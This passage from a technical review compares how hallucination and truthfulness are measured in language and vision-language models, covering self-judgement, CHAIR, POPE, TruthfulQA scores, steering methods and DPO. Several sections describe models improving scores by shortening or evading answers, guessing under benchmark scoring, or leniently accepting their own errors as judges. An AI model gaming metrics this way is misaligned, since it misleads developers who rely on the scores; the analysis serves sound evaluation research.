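This is what the view predicts. If the model could already tell what was in the image, training should bring its writing up to the level of its answers and leave the answers roughly where they were. (Yes/no accuracy on AMBER did rise by 3.6 points for the smaller model, so the closed scores weren't entirely flat.)

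However, the second reward uses human-made labels, so the training signal doesn't come only from the model's own judgement. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and together, using one round of training on the 7B model. With only the model's verdicts on its sentences, CHAIR per caption fell from 49.0 to 45.6. With only the second reward it fell to 44.0, and with both, to 32.0. The verdicts did little alone but helped when combined with the labels.

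The labels also cover the same object types that CHAIR counts, which may inflate the gain. Much of the gain still seems real, because it also appears in AMBER's description task, which uses other images. There, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 17.2%, while coverage of the objects in the images fell only from 49.6% to 45.7%.

Training on a stronger model's descriptions gave results that support the idea that training should stay within what a model can perceive. When the researchers trained the 7B model on 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL, a better model, the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination doubled to 62.7%. Training from the same starting point on as many texts selected by OSCAR lowered it to 15.4%. The researchers' explanation is that the weaker model learned from Qwen3-VL to mention details it couldn't see. Some of the increase may come from longer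 descriptions, since the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose much less, from 7.6% to 9.2%.

### A lower bound on writing errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that connects how well a model writes to how well it judges responses. For each prompt, they divide the plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. In their judging test, half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

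Nobody asks the model for a verdict in this test. A response counts as judged valid if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. With V as the largest number of valid responses for any prompt, the theorem is:

writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to all responses above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the training data.

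The proof treats the two kinds of judging mistake separately. If an error is above the cut-off, the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, while the judging test gives it a weight of at most half of 1/E. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the judging error rate. If a valid response is below the cut-off, a calibrated model must still put about as much probability below the cut-off as the training data do. Valid responses there have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to errors.

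Suppose someone asks a model for 1,000 people's birthdays in a fixed format. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", but the reply in the training data is always the right date. The model puts all its probability on the right date for 800 people and spreads it evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200.

- The cut-off is 1/364, or 0.2747%. For the 200 unknown birthdays, every date has a probability of 1/365, or 0.2740%, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one.
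- The judge therefore rejects 20% of the valid items and accepts none of the errors. Its error rate is 10%.
- Both the model and the training data put 80% of their probability above the cut-off, so δ is 0.
- The bound is 2 × 10% − 2/364 − 0 = 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365 = 19.9%.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the rate of writing errors. Better judging lowers that bound, but the actual rate can stay well above it. Suppose instead that, for each person, the model splits its probability equally between the right date and one wrong date. Both dates are above the cut-off, so the judge accepts the right date and only one of the 364 wrong ones. The judge's error rate is 0.14% and δ is 0, but the model writes the wrong date half the time.

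The judge scores well in this second case because the wrong dates in its test are random, while the model's mistakes are all of one kind. POPE's random questions have the same weakness, which is why the adversarial version exists. The theorem also doesn't directly connect POPE with CHAIR, because the theorem's judge is the probability of writing a response, and the Volvo example shows that a model's answer about whether something is true can follow a different ranking from that probability.

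Kalai and colleagues suggest another reason why a model might write things it could recognise as doubtful. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for mistakes to match, so that a mistake at a 90% threshold would lose nine points. Under today's scoring, a gap between what a model judges to be true and what it writes may partly reflect what developers reward rather than a loss of knowledge.

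### Models that write better than they judge

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue nearly the opposite in *The Generative AI Paradox*. People usually need to understand a kind of text before they can write it at an expert level. West and colleagues argue that generative models don't, because their training rewards them for reproducing expert text directly. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house but, when asked about it, answered that they had sketched only one.

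They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 language datasets, each with a written and a multiple-choice version. On ten of them, at least one of the models did better than the humans at writing but worse at choosing. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

The paradox is a claim about models relative to humans, so it doesn't imply that a model's writing score is higher than its judging score. In the image experiments, the generator was less accurate than the models that did the judging. The two scores are also hard to compare, since a written summary can be good in many ways but a multiple-choice answer has to match one option. Much of the evidence is therefore compatible with hidden knowledge. A model may recognise a correct fact it can't recall and still fail to spot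 a subtle flaw in a summary. But some models do write better than they judge. The small models in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study could add correctly but still approve a wrong sum.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar reversal for facts that change. After they replaced the answer to a made-up fact and continued training, the models wrote the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one. Frontier models have a milder version of the problem. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the US charts in a given week, they rejected the song that held that place a week earlier or later less often than they rejected a random song from the top ten. A developer who used such verdicts to filter training data could let outdated answers back in.

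A model may also have the same blind spots when it judges an answer as when it wrote it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was their own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

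### When a model's verdicts can train it

A model's rejections are useful for training to the extent that it rejects its errors more often than its correct statements. Suppose 20% of the objects in a set of descriptions are invented. If the model rejects half of the invented objects and 5% of the real ones, deleting everything it rejects reduces the invented share to about 12%. If it rejects 20% of both, the share stays at 20%, and training on what remains teaches the model to repeat its mistakes.

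The difference is likely to be large when the process of writing causes the error, because a fresh question removes the text that led to the mistake. The clock on the wall is one example, and the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described is another.

It is likely to be small when the model lacks the information or has learned something false, because the model then answers a new question from the same faulty knowledge. A popular misconception of the kind TruthfulQA collects could pass the model's own check every time. Catching such errors requires labels, a search tool or a different model as the judge. OSCAR's results suggest that even a simple check against labels can make the model's own verdicts much more useful.

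Developers can measure the difference before training by asking the model about both the correct and the incorrect statements in its own text, as Long and colleagues did. If the model is a poor judge, training it to write better may not improve its judgment. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to generate solutions became little better at judging them, and sometimes worse, whereas models trained to check their own solutions also became good at judging another model's. Agreement can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall, as it did with Alpaca, so developers have to score the written answers against an outside standard after every round.

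## The view that the free-form score is the unreliable one

Scoring a model's writing against an outside standard only helps if the scoring works. Li and colleagues designed POPE's yes/no questions because they thought CHAIR, a free-form score, didn't work well enough. If they were right, some gains on yes/no tests that seem not to transfer to free-form writing may be real improvements that the free-form score missed.

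### Small changes to the prompt

Li and colleagues gave five vision-language models two instructions that mean almost the same thing: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". These are the results for the first and second instruction:

| Model | Average length | CHAIR per object | CHAIR per caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 |
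| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 |

The change of wording moved LLaVA's per-caption score by 30 points, more than most interventions do. It also changed the ranking. mPLUG-Owl wrote fewer captions with invented objects than LLaVA did under the first instruction, but more under the second.

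Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of each task to show that POPE is steadier than CHAIR. The standard deviation was 3.2 points for CHAIR's per-object score and 0.8 for POPE's F1. But LLaVA answered "yes" to 95–99% of POPE's questions, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 however the question is worded. LLaVA's four F1 scores were close to that, ranging from 66.7 to 68.7. Their stability is therefore weak evidence that POPE is steadier, and a model with more balanced answers would have been a better test.

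Much of the variation in CHAIR scores is also real, because longer descriptions do contain more invented objects. The score becomes misleading when someone compares two sets of descriptions of different lengths and attributes the whole difference to accuracy.

### Objects that CHAIR miscounts

CHAIR's list of synonyms treats "seat" as a chair. Kaul and colleagues point out that a correct mention of a toilet seat therefore counts as a hallucination if the bathroom has no chair. They also describe how a model could get a perfect score by naming one real object in the whole test and answering "A natural scene" for every other image. It would have zero invented objects out of one mentioned.

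Their human check shows how often the matching goes wrong. CHAIR and THRONE gave the same result for about 70% of 55,000 descriptions. A person checked 55 descriptions on which the two methods agreed and 110 on which they differed. Where they differed, 23% of CHAIR's judgements were wrong, compared with 8% of THRONE's. When the results are weighted to reflect all the descriptions, CHAIR was right 91% of the time and THRONE 96%. THRONE's most common mistakes came from how object classes are defined. For example, MSCOCO's "tv" class includes computer monitors, but a judge model marks TV as absent when the description mentions a monitor.

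An error rate of 9% is large for a score that often falls between 8% and 15%. The errors mostly cancel out in a comparison if they are equally common before and after an intervention, but not if the intervention changes how the model writes, for instance by making it mention "customers" or "seats" more often.

### Saying less

A model can also improve its CHAIR score by stopping early. Suppose a model describes 100 images that contain 500 labelled objects in total, and an intervention makes it stop halfway through each description without changing a word of the first half. Most inventions come late, so the made-up figures might look like this:

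| | Full descriptions | First halves only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real objects mentioned | 400 | 300 |
| Invented objects mentioned | 60 | 15 |
| CHAIR per object | 60 / 460 = 13.0% | 15 / 315 = 4.8% |
| Recall | 400 / 500 = 80% | 300 / 500 = 60% |
| F1 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

CHAIR falls by almost two thirds although the model is no better at describing anything. The recall score shows that the model mentions fewer of the objects in the image. POPE doesn't have this problem, because the tester decides which objects the model has to answer about.

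Sandhu and colleagues' edit of 32 attention heads partly shows the same effect. It cut the number of invented objects, but the average caption also shrank from 61 words to 30. The researchers had trained the model to prefer MSCOCO's short, human-written captions over its own. They then repeated the test with fixed length limits. With a limit of 128 tokens, the original model invented an object in 51.3% of captions and the edited one in 21.5%, but the edited model's captions were still shorter, averaging 44 words compared with 84.

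A fairer comparison gives the two models different token limits so that their answers are similar in length. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model averaged 50 words and scored 28.0%, while the edited model averaged 44 words with a limit of 128. This shrinks the gap between their scores from 30 points to 6.5, and the remaining difference in length may explain some of those 6.5 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, traced how the steering method VTI shortens text. They held the text fixed and, at each step, compared the score of the token that ends the description with that of the highest-scoring alternative. VTI narrowed the gap throughout, so the model was more likely to stop. On 1,000 images, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score per caption fell from 48.8 to 40.7 and its descriptions became about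 a fifth shorter. Recall fell only from 77.7% to 75.1%, presumably because the later parts of a description add few new labelled objects. A large cut in length can therefore look harmless when judged by recall alone, so papers should report both recall and length.

In the same paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a more convincing improvement from their own method, MESA, which learns a steering direction while limiting other changes to the model's predictions. On Qwen-VL, it lowered CHAIR per caption from 38.7 to 29.0, while recall stayed at 72.7% and length rose slightly.

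Reporting recall is now fairly common, and *Beyond Logits* (2026) includes it alongside CHAIR. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) goes further. It adjusts its method until F1 matches the alternative's, then compares CHAIR scores. On Qwen2-VL, the method cut the per-caption CHAIR score from 30.0 to 21.0 with F1 held level.

### True but useless answers

Evasion does to truthfulness scores what brevity does to CHAIR. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after an intervention that makes it more cautious:

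| Written answers | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True and informative | 50 | 40 |
| Evasive ("Opinions differ on this") | 10 | 40 |
| False | 40 | 20 |

The share of truthful answers rises from 60% to 80%, but the share that is both truthful and informative falls from 50% to 40%. A multiple-choice test with no evasive option would show none of the apparent gain in truthfulness.

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which improved their scores from a GPT-4 judge but lowered their scores on a metric that compares meanings.

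### How well hallucination metrics agree

Kulkarni and colleagues tested six sets of metrics on four datasets, with 37 language models and five ways of choosing tokens. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, come with responses already labelled as hallucinated or not, so the researchers could check the metrics against the labels. The scores below are weighted F1, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.50–0.56:

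| Metric | Average | Range over five sets of responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Combination of five metrics | 0.73 | 0.45–0.87 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| K-BertScore, similarity in meaning to the source | 0.66 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Q², which generates questions and compares answers | 0.57 | 0.40–0.87 |
| UniEval's consistency score | 0.54 | 0.36–0.75 |

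The GPT-4 judge did best on average but still disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. Q² was far better than GPT-4 on one set of responses and worse than guessing on others. Even a good score can mislead when most responses in a set are hallucinated. On one such set, the consistency metric scored 0.75 by marking 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinated, much like a model that answers "yes" to every POPE question.

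The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Most rank correlations were weak or close to zero, and on Begin the consistency metric and GPT-4 tended to rank responses in opposite orders. A researcher's choice of metric could therefore determine whether an intervention appears to work.

The "GPT-4" judge was in fact GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, so stronger judges may do better. But a stronger judge would not fix a flaw in the instructions for TruthfulQA. Under them, an answer counted as hallucinated if it was consistent with the reference answers but included more than they did, so a true extra detail could count against a model. This again favours short answers.

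### Judges with and without the right answer

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that the task given to a judge model matters more than the model's size. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer difficult mathematics problems, which a program could mark exactly. They then measured each judge's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

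DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether an answer was correct, and 0.98 when it only had to check whether the answer matched the correct one it was given. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 on the same matching task. Chandak and colleagues also collected human judgements on two sets of exam questions. When strong judges had no reference answer, they made more than 80% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

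Errors of this kind can make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an intervention raises the true share of correct answers from 50% to 60%. The measured share rises from 62.5% to 69.0%, so a 10-point gain looks like 6.5 points. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, they shrink the measured gain but can't turn it into a loss.

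The judge's error rates may change, though. If an intervention makes wrong answers more persuasive, the judge will accept more of them, and the score may rise even though the answers are no better. The choice of judge also matters, since *Verification Mirage* found that models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models.

A reference answer isn't always available. Matching a reply to one works for questions with a single correct answer, but Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their exam questions because the wording was too vague without the options or allowed several answers. A judge that rates a reply for flattery has no correct reply to compare it with.

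### What 20 to 25 prompts can show

Tests of written answers can be very small. LLaVA-Bench, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues scored with GPT-4o, has 60 questions about 24 images. If a share p of n independent answers fail, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a failure rate of 40%, this gives:

| Prompts | Margin on one score | Margin on the difference between two scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
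| 20 | ±21 points | ±30 points |
| 25 | ±19 points | ±27 points |
| 60 | ±12 points | ±18 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±6 points |

A model that fails on 10 of 25 prompts could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 21% to 59%. If an intervention cuts the failures from 10 to 5, the drop could be due to chance.

The last column treats the two scores as coming from separate samples. Using the same prompts before and after usually helps, because only the prompts whose result changes matter. Still, at least six results have to change, all in the same direction, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If each change were equally likely to go either way, six changes would all go the same way about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. Even a model that fails on none of 25 prompts could have a failure rate of 11%, or 14% with 20 prompts.

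Closed questions have an advantage here because they are easy to ask in large numbers. POPE gets 3,000 answers from the same 500 images that give CHAIR 500 captions. However, six answers about one image carry less information than six answers about different images. Larger free-form tests are also possible. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) averages CHAIR over five random samples of 500 images. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) reran a competing method on 5,000 images because that method's developers had used only 500.

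### Answers that don't need the question

Closed questions have faults of their own. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the correct option without seeing the question:

| Test | Random guessing | Accuracy without the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options | 10% | 41% |
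| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |

For MMMU-Pro, the model didn't see the image either. The TruthfulQA result is awkward because TruthfulQA introduced the two-option version to remove a shortcut, picking the "odd one out" among four options. GPT-4 Turbo generated MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right one easier to spot.

These results show that the options contain clues, but not that models normally use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But an intervention that trains a model on closed questions could teach it to use such clues, which would raise its score without changing what it writes.

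On the mathematics problems, ordinary multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the marks for written answers (π of only 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. Asking about each option separately gave a total score close to that for written answers (about 50% against 52%), but the two tests still often differed on which problems the model could solve (π of only 0.43).

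Cost is a weaker argument for closed questions than it used to be. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that written answers with a matching judge cost no more than multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when they were given options, and the extra text cost more than the judge.

### Which disagreements could be noise

In many of the cases where one score improves and the other gets worse, the changes are small enough to be chance. With FLASH on Shikra, both scores moved by less than half a point. Fu and colleagues' result for DoLa on LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct could also be chance. The test had 817 questions, so the margin of error on each change is almost 5 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples, and neither score moved that far.

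The scoring rule can also determine whether a small change is a rise or a fall. Between MiniGPT4 and its successor, the THRONE score fell by 0.3 points when all nine of the judges' answers had to agree, but rose from 71.3 to 71.7 when Kaul and colleagues counted a simple majority instead. The ten-point fall from LLaVA-v1.3 to v1.5, measured on 5,000 images, is too large for the scoring rule or chance to explain, although the score rose on Objects365.

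In most of the disagreements that are clearly too large to be noise, one score moved a lot and the other hardly moved. With DoLa on LLaMA2-13B-Chat, the MC2 score rose by 12 points, while the share of truthful written answers rose by less than one point, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The other three such cases are OSCAR's training, Qian and colleagues' blocking of attention to the image, and Kaul and colleagues' training on object lists with a list written first.

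Saying less may explain a little of OSCAR's gain, since the model's coverage of objects also fell slightly. It can't explain the gain from object lists, because THRONE's recall rose from 56.4% to 77.0% along with its precision. Only the DoLa result fits the view that a free-form score missed a real improvement, and that result is equally consistent with the written answers not improving. In the other three cases, the free-form score showed a large change that the closed questions barely detected.

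## Whether ranking the true answer higher makes written answers truer

DoLa's large gain was in MC2. Like MC1, MC2 depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to TruthfulQA's reference answers, so an intervention can improve both scores without changing the answers the model writes.

### How a ranking can flip while the reply stays the same

Suppose a model gives a true reference answer a probability of one in a million and a false one a probability of two in a million. An intervention raises the true answer to three in a million and leaves the false one unchanged. MC1 for this question goes from 0 to 1, and MC2 from 0.33 to 0.60. But the model is still very unlikely to write either answer. The chance of seeing the true one in 1,000 sampled replies is only 0.3%.

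A small change in per-token probability can produce such a flip. If the true answer has ten tokens, a total probability of one in a million works out to an average of about 25% per token (0.251¹⁰), and three in a million to 28%. With greedy decoding, if the model's usual reply begins with a token at 40%, raising another token from 25% to 28% doesn't change the output.

A model may also start giving a true reply in place of its usual false one without changing how it ranks the reference answers, because neither reply is among them. The ranking is a good guide to written answers only if whatever makes a listed true answer more probable also makes other true wordings more probable, and that has to be tested.

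### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the idea that a model may know more than it writes. Their method, ITI, works like this:

1. Add each reference answer to its question, run the model, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. The best head in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, reached 83.3% accuracy.
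3. Choose the 48 best heads. For each one, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
4. While the model writes, push those heads' outputs in that direction at every token.

On LLaMA-7B this barely raised MC1, from 25.7% to 25.9%, but it raised the share of truthful written answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. Some of that gain came from evasive answers, so the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose by 13 points rather than 17.5. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice score would still have dismissed a method that clearly improved the model's replies.

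Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers gave an even sharper split. MC1 fell to 24.2%, while truthful written answers rose to 47.1%.

In a separate comparison, pushing along the classifiers' own directions gave 36.3% truthful answers, while pushing along the difference between averages gave 45.1%. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also found in three newer models that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the best for steering, and that the best steering directions were closer to the difference between averages. So having a classifier that detects truth well from a model's activations isn't enough to know how to make the model write true answers.

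### DoLa

For each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. It then favours tokens that gained probability between that layer and the last. In an example from *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout the layers, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later ones.

With DoLa, LLaMA-7B's MC1 score rose from 25.6% to 32.2%, and its share of truthful written answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%. On LLaMA-33B, MC2 rose by 12.8 points, but truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. That fall isn't as bad as it looks, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the share of questions answered that way dropped from 38% to 8% with DoLa. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the original model declined to comment, while the model with DoLa wrote that they make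 it harder to hide, which the judge marked false. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%.

The MC2 figures are odd. DoLa raised all four sizes of LLaMA from between 40.6 and 49.5 to between 62.3 and 64.9, while MC1 changed much less. The scoring may explain this. When the model writes, DoLa removes improbable tokens with the same cut-off as VCD. In multiple choice, removing them would give many reference answers a probability of zero, so Chuang and colleagues gave such tokens a score of −1,000 instead. Taken literally, this means one improbable token lowers an answer's log-probability by about 1,000, which outweighs everything else. The answer with the fewest improbable tokens would take nearly all the probability, and MC2 for that question would be close to 1 or 0 depending on whether that answer was true.

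Fu and colleagues found that DoLa raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's MC2 score by 12 points, but other researchers haven't always found a gain. For the same model, *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall from 47.7 to 47.1, and *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall from 53.3 to 53.1. The 12-point rise is therefore more likely to come from how Fu and colleagues ran or scored DoLa than from better knowledge that the written answers didn't show.

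### Newer methods scored both ways

TruthFlow trains a small extra model to produce a different steering vector for each question. REAL keeps ITI's steering method but chooses the attention heads by training a small network on each head's outputs. LoFiT, which Zhan and colleagues use for comparison, learns its steering vectors from pairs of better and worse answers. TRACESTEER works on diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill it in over several rounds. It adjusts the steering in each round.

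The table shows changes in percentage points. For ITI and fine-tuning on the LLaMA models, the change in informativeness is a new calculation that assumes the combined score is a simple product.

| Intervention | Model | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful | Informative | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITI | LLaMA-7B | +0.2 | – | +17.5 | about −8 | Li, Patel and colleagues |
| ITI | Vicuna | +5.6 | – | +33.0 | about −9 | Li, Patel and colleagues |
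| Fine-tuning | LLaMA-7B | −1.5 | – | +15.5 | about −20 | Li, Patel and colleagues |
| DoLa | LLaMA-7B | +6.6 | +23.2 | +11.7 | +2.0 | Chuang and colleagues |
| DoLa | LLaMA-33B | −1.2 | +12.8 | −6.1 | +23.4 | Chuang and colleagues |
| DoLa | Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | −0.7 | +3.2 | 0.0 | Wang, Cao and colleagues |
| DoLa | Mistral 7B v0.3 | −10.0 | −17.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | Wang, Cao and colleagues |
| ITI | Llama 2 13B | −1.0 | −3.2 | −4.6 | −2.0 | Wang, Cao and colleagues |
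| TruthFlow | Llama 3 8B | +8.3 | +9.0 | +12.5 | +2.7 | Wang, Cao and colleagues |
| ITI | Qwen2.5 7B | −15.7 | −19.7 | −18.6 | +3.1 | Zhan and colleagues |
| REAL | Llama 2 7B | +8.5 | +13.7 | +44.4 | +22.3 | Zhan and colleagues |
| LoFiT | Llama 2 7B | +31.0 | +32.3 | +34.4 | +13.5 | Zhan and colleagues |
| TRACESTEER | LLaDA 8B | +21.3 | +14.1 | +8.2 | +7.4 | *TRACESTEER* |
| TRACESTEER, no limit on size of edits | LLaDA 8B | +14.8 | +9.8 | −37.7 | −71.3 | *TRACESTEER* |
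| Example answers in the prompt | LLaDA 8B | +8.2 | −0.7 | −4.1 | −2.5 | *TRACESTEER* |

The most extreme case comes from an experiment that removed the training penalty that keeps TRACESTEER's edits small. The ranking score, MC1, still rose from the original model's 22.1% to 36.9%, but truthful written answers fell from 49.2% to 11.5%, and informative ones from 82.0% to 10.7%. The percentages fit a test of 122 questions, which would mean the number of truthful answers dropped from 60 to 14.

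The size of a gain on one score also poorly predicts the size of the gain on the other. LoFiT raised MC1 more than three times as much as REAL did on the same model, but the model's written answers were truthful more often with REAL (77.6%) than with LoFiT (67.7%).

Some recent work does not rank answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) describes a method that stores the next-token scores a model produces while reading true answers, then adds them in when the model writes something similar. This raised the share of truthful answers from 49.6% to 52.0% on Qwen2.5-3B. DoLa did not change the share on that model and raised it by 0.9 points on the 7B version.

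### Where the two scores disagree

These studies allow 59 comparisons between an intervention and the unmodified model, excluding experiments that removed part of a method. MC1 and judged truthfulness moved in the same direction in 43 comparisons and in opposite directions in 16. In 13 of those 16, the ranking got worse while the written answers became more truthful. The reverse happened in the other three.

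The two scores moved in opposite directions in 11 of the 21 comparisons that tested new decoding rules, but in only 2 of the 34 that tested edits to activations. They also did so in three of the other four comparisons, which used fine-tuning or example answers in the prompt. The difference between decoding rules and activation edits also appears within Wang, Cao and colleagues' study, which tested up to six methods on each of six models using the same 409 questions. The correlation between the change in MC1 and the change in truthfulness was about 0.76 for activation edits and about −0.06 for the two decoding rules, DoLa and activation decoding.

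A likely reason is that decoding rules distort the scores of tokens the model wouldn't choose. The cut-off removes those tokens when the model writes, but they count when the tester scores a fixed sentence. An edit to activations changes the computation behind all the tokens, so it is more likely to affect both test scores.

Most of the individual disagreements are small. With 409 questions, the margin of error on a change in truthfulness is about 7 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples. Only three of Wang, Cao and colleagues' 31 changes are larger than that. The contrast between decoding rules and activation edits is harder to attribute to chance, though the comparisons share questions and baselines, so they aren't independent.

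The two scores may not come from exactly the same intervention. DoLa penalises repetition when the model writes but not when it ranks answers. *DISCO* calculates its steering vectors for written answers from 1,330 true and 1,548 false answers, and uses a different set of examples for multiple choice.

Multiple-choice and written scores agree better when the intervention changes the question. *No One Size Fits All* tested GPT-4o on TruthfulQA questions rewritten in five fixed ways, and both scores moved in the same direction each time. Adding detail lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 80.7% to 67.9% and written accuracy from 49.6% to 44.1%, while simplifying the question raised both slightly. The paper also tested nine methods that learn which rewrite to use. All nine improved written answers, but three lowered multiple-choice accuracy.

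### Gains that don't carry over to other questions

Li, Patel and colleagues also checked whether ITI helped outside TruthfulQA. They used two collections of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and had GPT-4 invent a plausible false answer to each question. They counted how often the true answer was more probable than the invented one. With ITI, this share rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. They concluded that ITI at least did no harm on these questions.

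Wang, Cao and colleagues used the same question sets but judged written answers, and got the opposite result. On Llama 3 8B, ITI lowered the share of truthful answers from 57.8% to 49.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.0% to 58.6% on TriviaQA. On HaluEval's questions, the share fell from 36.7% to 25.8%. The drops are too large to be noise on sets of 3,610 and 10,000 questions. The studies used different models, so the type of score may not fully explain the disagreement, especially as ITI also lowered both scores on Qwen2.5. But the original evidence that ITI is safe to use on other questions comes entirely from rankings, and the written answers don't support it.

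### Training on preference pairs

The same problem can arise when developers train a model to prefer some answers to others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It rewards the model for increasing this margin:

margin = log(P now / P at start) for the better response − log(P now / P at start) for the worse response

Nothing in the formula requires the better response to become more probable. Here is a made-up case:

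| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better response | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| Worse response | 1.00% | 0.01% |
| Everything else | 98.00% | 99.49% |

The better response was as probable as the worse one and is now 50 times as probable as the worse one, so the margin between their log probabilities has grown from 0 to 3.9. But the model writes the better response half as often as before.

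A growing margin doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. If the worse response starts out 100 times as probable as the better one and ends up 10 times as probable, the margin has grown by 2.3, but the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Developers can check for this with ranking accuracy, which counts the pairs in which the better response is more probable. Ranking accuracy still wouldn't reveal the problem in the table, where the ranking is correct but both responses have become less probable.

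Researchers call the fall in the better response's probability *likelihood displacement*, and it is common in practice. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows training in which the better response's probability rises slowly and then declines, while the worse response's falls throughout. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for DPO to push both probabilities towards zero.

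Similar responses seem to make displacement worse, according to work that *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews. For example, two answers about when the Declaration of Independence was signed might be "on July 4, 1776" (false) and "on August 2, 1776" (true). The words before the date cancel out of the margin. Training makes "1776" less probable after "July 4" and, because the two contexts are so alike, may make it less probable after "August 2" as well. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a related effect in a test with a single training pair, where one training step also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the better one but hardly affected an unrelated response.

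*LeanPO* (2025), a paper on video models, lists three other proposed causes: limited model capacity, conflicting signals from different training examples, and a poor starting point from earlier training. It also notes that the lost probability can go to responses outside the training pairs. Whether displacement is harmful depends on what those responses are. If they are true answers worded differently, the model's replies may improve even as the listed true answer becomes rarer. The probabilities of the training pairs don't show what those other responses are, so someone has to check what the model writes.

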